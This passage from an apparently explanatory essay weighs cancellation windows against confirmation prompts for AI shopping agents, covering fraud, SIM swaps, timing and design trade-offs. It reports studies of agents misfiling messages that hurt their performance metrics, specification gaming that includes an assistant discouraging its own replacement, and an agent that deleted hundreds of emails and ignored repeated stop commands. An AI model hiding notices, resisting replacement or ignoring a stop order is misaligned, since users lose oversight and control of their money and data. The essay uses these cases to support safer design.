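NCSC advises victims to search for words such as "password", "payment", "order" and "security" before deleting anything. A notice headed "Buying Thursday at 9 p.m." contains none of these words, so an emailed copy should have "order" in its subject line. It would be better to show the notice in the wallet's app, where newsletters can't bury it, and keep it at the top of the screen until the user responds. This takes little effort, but it doesn't help someone who has muted the app.

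An agent that reads the user's email could also detect a flood of messages and ask the wallet to stop every cancellation timer. But then anyone could delay the user's purchases by spending a dollar to flood their inbox.

A thief can instead take over the user's phone number through a SIM swap, in which they get the phone company to move the number to a SIM card they control. The victim's texts and calls then go to the thief. *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026), from the British fraud prevention service Cifas, reports five times as many unauthorised swaps in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* (2026) gives the total as 4,109. Takeovers of online retail accounts rose by 84% over the same period. Cifas' *Fraudscape 2026* (2026) says some criminals who take over accounts also switch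 off alerts and change the account details gradually.

A notice tied to the user's handset, unlike a text message, would still reach them after a SIM swap. The wallet should also cancel any purchase the user doesn't approve for a few days after anyone changes the contact details or turns off alerts. But people who have just bought a new phone would lose some purchases they wanted.

SIM swaps are still much rarer than bad shops. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, IC3 (2026), received 971 complaints from Americans about SIM swaps in 2025, compared with 56,478 about goods that never arrived or payments that sellers never received. Victims don't report every crime, but the large gap suggests that the unfamiliar shop is a bigger risk to the espresso buyer than a SIM swap.

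If one flagged purchase in a thousand were a $1,000 order from a thief who had hidden the notice, the average cost of waiting would rise from $4.40 to $5.40, still less than the $7.13 for asking. Asking becomes cheaper when about one flagged purchase in 365 is such a theft, assuming that a prompt would stop them all. That rate could well rise if many agents treated silence as consent, because thieves would have more to gain from hiding notices.

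### The agent files the notice away

A cancellation window can fail when the agent also manages the user's inbox, because the user may not see the purchase notice in time. An agent told to clear out routine messages might archive the notice because it looks like any other automated email. The agent might also have a reason to hide the notice if the company behind the agent measures it by how many errands it completes, since every cancellation would count against it.

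In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) tested whether agents would hide messages for this kind of reason. Each agent sorted 20 emails for a product manager and was told that messages on one topic, such as billing complaints, counted against its performance. They measured how much more often the agent misfiled important messages on that topic than other important messages.

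When the instructions openly permitted this, the gap ranged from 25 to 72 percentage points for four of the six models. The other two, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, showed almost no gap. Llama 3.3 70B, the worst of the six, still had a gap of about 20 points when told never to let the topic affect its handling. A shopping company is unlikely to give an agent that permission, so honest misfiling is probably the more common problem.

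Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) ran a related test in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, in which the agent had a more personal motive. They showed an email assistant a colleague's suggestion that the user switch to a better email assistant, then checked whether it told the user to ignore this message more often than a similar one about replacing a Slack assistant. This was one of eight tests of whether models would score well by doing something their users didn't intend. Every leading model they tested did so in most of the eight. Telling models not to use a particular trick generally made it less common but didn't eliminate it.

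An agent can also lose its instructions. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete but to wait for her approval before deleting any. This had worked on a small test inbox. According to her account on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, her real inbox was so large that the software condensed the earlier conversation to make room, and her instruction was lost. The agent then deleted hundreds of emails.

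An instruction such as "never archive purchase notices" could be lost in the same way. It is safer if the mail service blocks the agent from moving those messages, or if the wallet sends them somewhere the agent can't reach. The user then has one more place to check, which is inconvenient for someone who uses an agent to handle their messages.

### The notice doesn't help

A notice that gives only the shop and the price won't tell the buyer that the espresso machine needs a water pipe or has the wrong plug. A full list of specifications wouldn't help either, because few people would read it. It would be more useful if the wallet showed the problem that buyers mention most often when they return that model, such as "Most returns: too tall for a standard cabinet."

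Such warnings also make people cancel good purchases. In the cost model's example, a warning that makes users cancel an extra 4% of good purchases costs about 78 cents per flagged purchase. To offset that, it has to increase the share of bad purchases that users cancel by 13 percentage points. A shop could also plant complaints about a rival's machine, so the wallet would need return records from a trusted source.

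A cancellation window can also fail when several notices arrive at once, because each purchase may be too small to be worth checking even if the total is large. Suppose that checking a purchase takes two minutes, which the user values at $1, and catches 60% of bad purchases. If 2% of purchases are bad, checking one $300 order saves $3.60 on average, so it is worthwhile. Checking a $50 order saves only 60 cents, so the user might reasonably skip it. Six $50 orders put the same $300 at risk, but checking them all would take twelve minutes, which the user values at $6, and would still save only $3.60 on average.

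When an agent places several small orders, the user can make a sensible decision about each one without checking the total. The orders may also have different cancellation deadlines, and some make sense only together. A user who cancels an espresso machine probably also wants to cancel the filters that fit it, but the notice for the filters may not mention the machine.

Thieves have exploited small charges before. *Fee Scam By Fraudsters Went Unnoticed*, by Sears, describes a 2010 US case in which they charged 1.35 million cards a total of $9.5 million, usually once per card. The charges ranged from 20 cents to $10, and cardholders noticed only 78,724 of them, or about 6%. ExecutiveGov reported that some people who noticed a charge didn't bother to dispute it. These were completed charges on a card statement, so a notice of a pending purchase should attract more attention. More recently,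 Frontier Economics found some evidence that British fraudsters were asking victims for several smaller payments instead of one large one.

The wallet can group notices by errand, with a total and a shared deadline, and apply its flagging rules to the total. Six $50 orders would then get the same check as one $300 order. But grouping makes the first order wait for the others. If the wallet sends one summary each evening, a purchase waits 12 hours on average before its timer starts. If delay costs a dollar a day, that wait costs about 50 cents.

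A "cancel all" button would also be risky. If one of the six orders is bad and losing each of the five good ones costs the user more than $10, cancelling all six costs more than letting the bad one through.

### The wait does the damage

A purchase can fail even when the cancellation notice works, because the item may sell out during the window. In the cost model's example, a confirmation prompt becomes better than a cancellation window once about one in six offers disappears before the window closes. This assumes that users who answer a prompt do so while the offer is still open.

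A cancellation window can also fail if the price rises before it closes, because the window has to restart. Stating a higher maximum price in the notice avoids the restart, but the user may then pay the higher price without noticing.

For medicine, the wait can matter more than the money. Suppose the user takes one tablet a day and has three left, and delivery takes two days. The order can wait only one more day, so a 26-hour window could make the user miss a dose. The agent could reorder when ten tablets are left, which would leave time for a window. But the user would then pay earlier and might be left with tablets they can't use if the doctor changes the prescription.

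Last-minute travel often can't wait for a long cancellation window. If a user needs to fly home tonight, the agent should phone them instead of starting a long timer. The user could also tell it in advance to buy any ticket under $400 if they don't pick up. That would get them home, but it removes the last check when a mistake may be hard to reverse.

A system that never allows exceptions can block an urgent purchase, as Compound's seven-day wait blocked an urgent repair. But if urgency shortens the window, fraudulent shops will claim to be almost out of stock. The wallet should accept a claim of urgency only from the user or from a source the shop doesn't control, such as a pharmacy's record of when the user's last prescription runs out. The user will still miss some honest sales that end before the wallet can confirm them.

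A seller's refusal to reserve an item is weak evidence of fraud, because many honest shops don't offer reservations. The agent could look for the same machine at a shop that does, or at one with free returns. If switching costs $5 more, it is worthwhile only if the expected loss at the first shop is more than $5. With a 2% chance of a bad purchase, a 48% chance of cancelling it, and a $300 loss if it isn't cancelled, the expected loss is $3.12.

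### The user cancels, but the purchase goes through

Yue watched OpenClaw delete her emails and sent it several messages telling it to stop. The last, at 6:03 p.m., was "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent carried on, and Yue had to step in physically, according to OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026).

She was sending her commands to the agent that was misbehaving. A cancel button that messages the shopping agent could fail in the same way, which is another reason for the wallet, not the agent, to hold the payment and receive the cancellation.

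The wallet can also fail. If its servers go down at eight on Thursday evening, the user can't cancel before the nine o'clock deadline. When the service returns, the wallet should extend the deadline by at least the length of the outage before it pays. On a busy shopping day, this extension would delay thousands of orders that users want, and some would miss a sale.

A user might also tap "cancel" on an underground train with no phone signal, and the cancellation would reach the wallet a few minutes late. The wallet could accept cancellations for 15 minutes after the stated deadline. If a day's delay costs a dollar, the extra wait would cost about a cent. The notice shouldn't mention the extra time, or users would start treating the later time as the deadline.

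Time zones can cause longer disagreements about when the window closes. Suppose the notice gives the deadline as "9 p.m." without specifying that this is London time, and the user has just flown to New York. They cancel at 8 p.m. New York time, thinking they have an hour left, but the wallet paid four hours earlier. The notice should name the time zone, and the wallet should update the displayed time when the user travels. Updating it requires the phone's time zone, which some users may prefer not to share.

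If the agent has already paid, the shop may stop accepting cancellations before the user's window ends. The agent's company might count 24 hours from the notice while the shop counts from the order, or the shop might refuse cancellations once it prints a shipping label. The notice should give a deadline slightly before the shop's earliest possible cutoff. The user may get less time than the shop would have allowed, but the company avoids promising a cancellation that the shop could refuse.

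A published cancellation deadline offers little protection against a dishonest seller. In the 2010 card fraud, people who phoned the number on their statement found it disconnected or reached a recording, and nobody called them back. To cancel an order from a shop like that, a user needs the wallet to still be holding the payment.

### People become less careful

A cancellation window may lead users to check purchases less carefully, and designers to loosen the flagging rules or raise the agent's spending limit. This is risk compensation, the tendency to take more risks when a safeguard is in place.

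Extra risk can easily offset the protection a window provides. In the cost model's example, a window stops 48% of the losses from bad purchases. The expected loss returns to its earlier level if the designer then lets the agent make purchases that put $577 at risk instead of $300, or if a less careful agent makes bad purchases 3.8% of the time instead of 2%. The user also has to put up with the notices and the waiting.

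Nobody appears to have measured whether cancellation windows make people careless. The closest evidence comes from Britain's refunds for scam victims, which could have made people careless about payments. Frontier Economics found no sign that they had, and the Payment Systems Regulator's data page (PSR, 2026) shows no indication that people have become significantly less cautious.

The refund policy's record is weaker evidence than it seems that people stay careful when they are protected. In a January 2025 survey that Frontier Economics cites, only 24% of consumers knew about the policy, so most could not have been relying on it. The regulator measures caution by how often banks reject claims for carelessness, but banks told Frontier Economics that this ground for rejection was hard to use, so few rejections may not mean that customers were careful. Shoppers who see a cancel button every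 week will know about it and may come to rely on it.

Evidence from road safety is mixed on whether protection makes people take more risks. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* describes one study in which helmets had no effect on cyclists' speed and another in which men, but not women, rode faster with a helmet. It also cites a meta-analysis that found helmets reduced injuries, with limited evidence of negative effects. People may therefore take somewhat more risk when protected and still be safer overall.

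The British banks are a better guide to what designers might do. They tightened their fraud controls when the refund rule made them pay for more of the losses. A company that pays nothing when its agent's notice fails has less reason to be careful. Making it pay for some of the resulting losses would help, although it might then flag too many purchases and tire its users.

A simpler check is to record how many bad purchases the agent proposes, including those that users cancel. If the company counts only the purchases that go through, it can miss that the agent is getting worse, because attentive users cancel the bad ones. But this check requires users to say why they cancelled, which adds a question to a step that should take one tap.

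### Mixed designs

Designers can combine a window with features of a prompt, or add another person. Each combination fixes one problem and introduces another.

| Design | Failure it removes | Failure it adds |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt above a set amount | A large purchase going through unseen | Good large purchases fail if the user is away |
| A timer that starts when the user opens the notice | The window closing before the user sees the notice | Purchases stall if nobody opens it |
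| Notifying a second person | One missed or hidden notice defeating the check | Each person may leave the checking to the other |
| Early release of a good purchase | Waiting after the user has made up their mind | Users may release bad purchases by habit |

Requiring confirmation above a set amount limits what a thief can steal by hiding purchase notices from the user, but only if the limit applies to a running total. With a $1,000 limit on each order, a thief could place three $900 orders in a day. With a $1,000 limit on the day's total, the second order would need approval. But a user who has already bought a $999 laptop that day might then have to approve a carton of milk.

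Starting the timer when the user opens the notice protects people who are asleep, travelling or ill. Suppose 80% of users open the notice, 60% of those spot a bad purchase, and the wallet drops any order whose notice stays unopened. Compared with an ordinary window, the share of bad purchases that go through falls from 52% to 32%, but about a fifth of good purchases fail. With the other example values, the cost per flagged purchase rises from $4.40 to about $6.92, nearly as much as a confirmation prompt. But for losses above about $930, this design costs less than an ordinary window.

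The wallet also has to verify that a person opened the notice. If an inbox agent opens it, the timer may start while the user is still asleep. The wallet can prevent this by starting the timer only after the user unlocks the wallet's own app and opens the notice there.

Notifying a second person forces a thief to flood two inboxes or take over two phone numbers. It may also help a user whom a scammer is coaching, which is the aim of India's trusted-person proposal. If the second person independently catches 30% of bad purchases, the pair catches about 64%, compared with 48% for the user alone. That saves about 94 cents per flagged purchase before the cost of the second notice.

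If the user relaxes because somebody else is checking, and the user's own rate falls below about 26%, the pair does worse than the user did alone. The user also loses privacy, since the second person might learn about a medical purchase or see their own birthday present. Letting the second person pause an order but not cancel it would limit the harm from a mistaken or hostile objection, though each such pause would still delay a good purchase.

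Early release lets a user end the cancellation window before it expires, as with the "Buy now" button on the espresso notice. If half of the users with good purchases tap the button soon after the notice arrives, it reduces the cost of waiting by about 49 cents per flagged purchase. But if tapping it becomes a habit and the share of bad purchases that users cancel falls from 48% to 40%, that saving is lost. For example, a user who taps "Buy now" on Wednesday evening just to clear the screen loses a second evening at home to measure the shelf.
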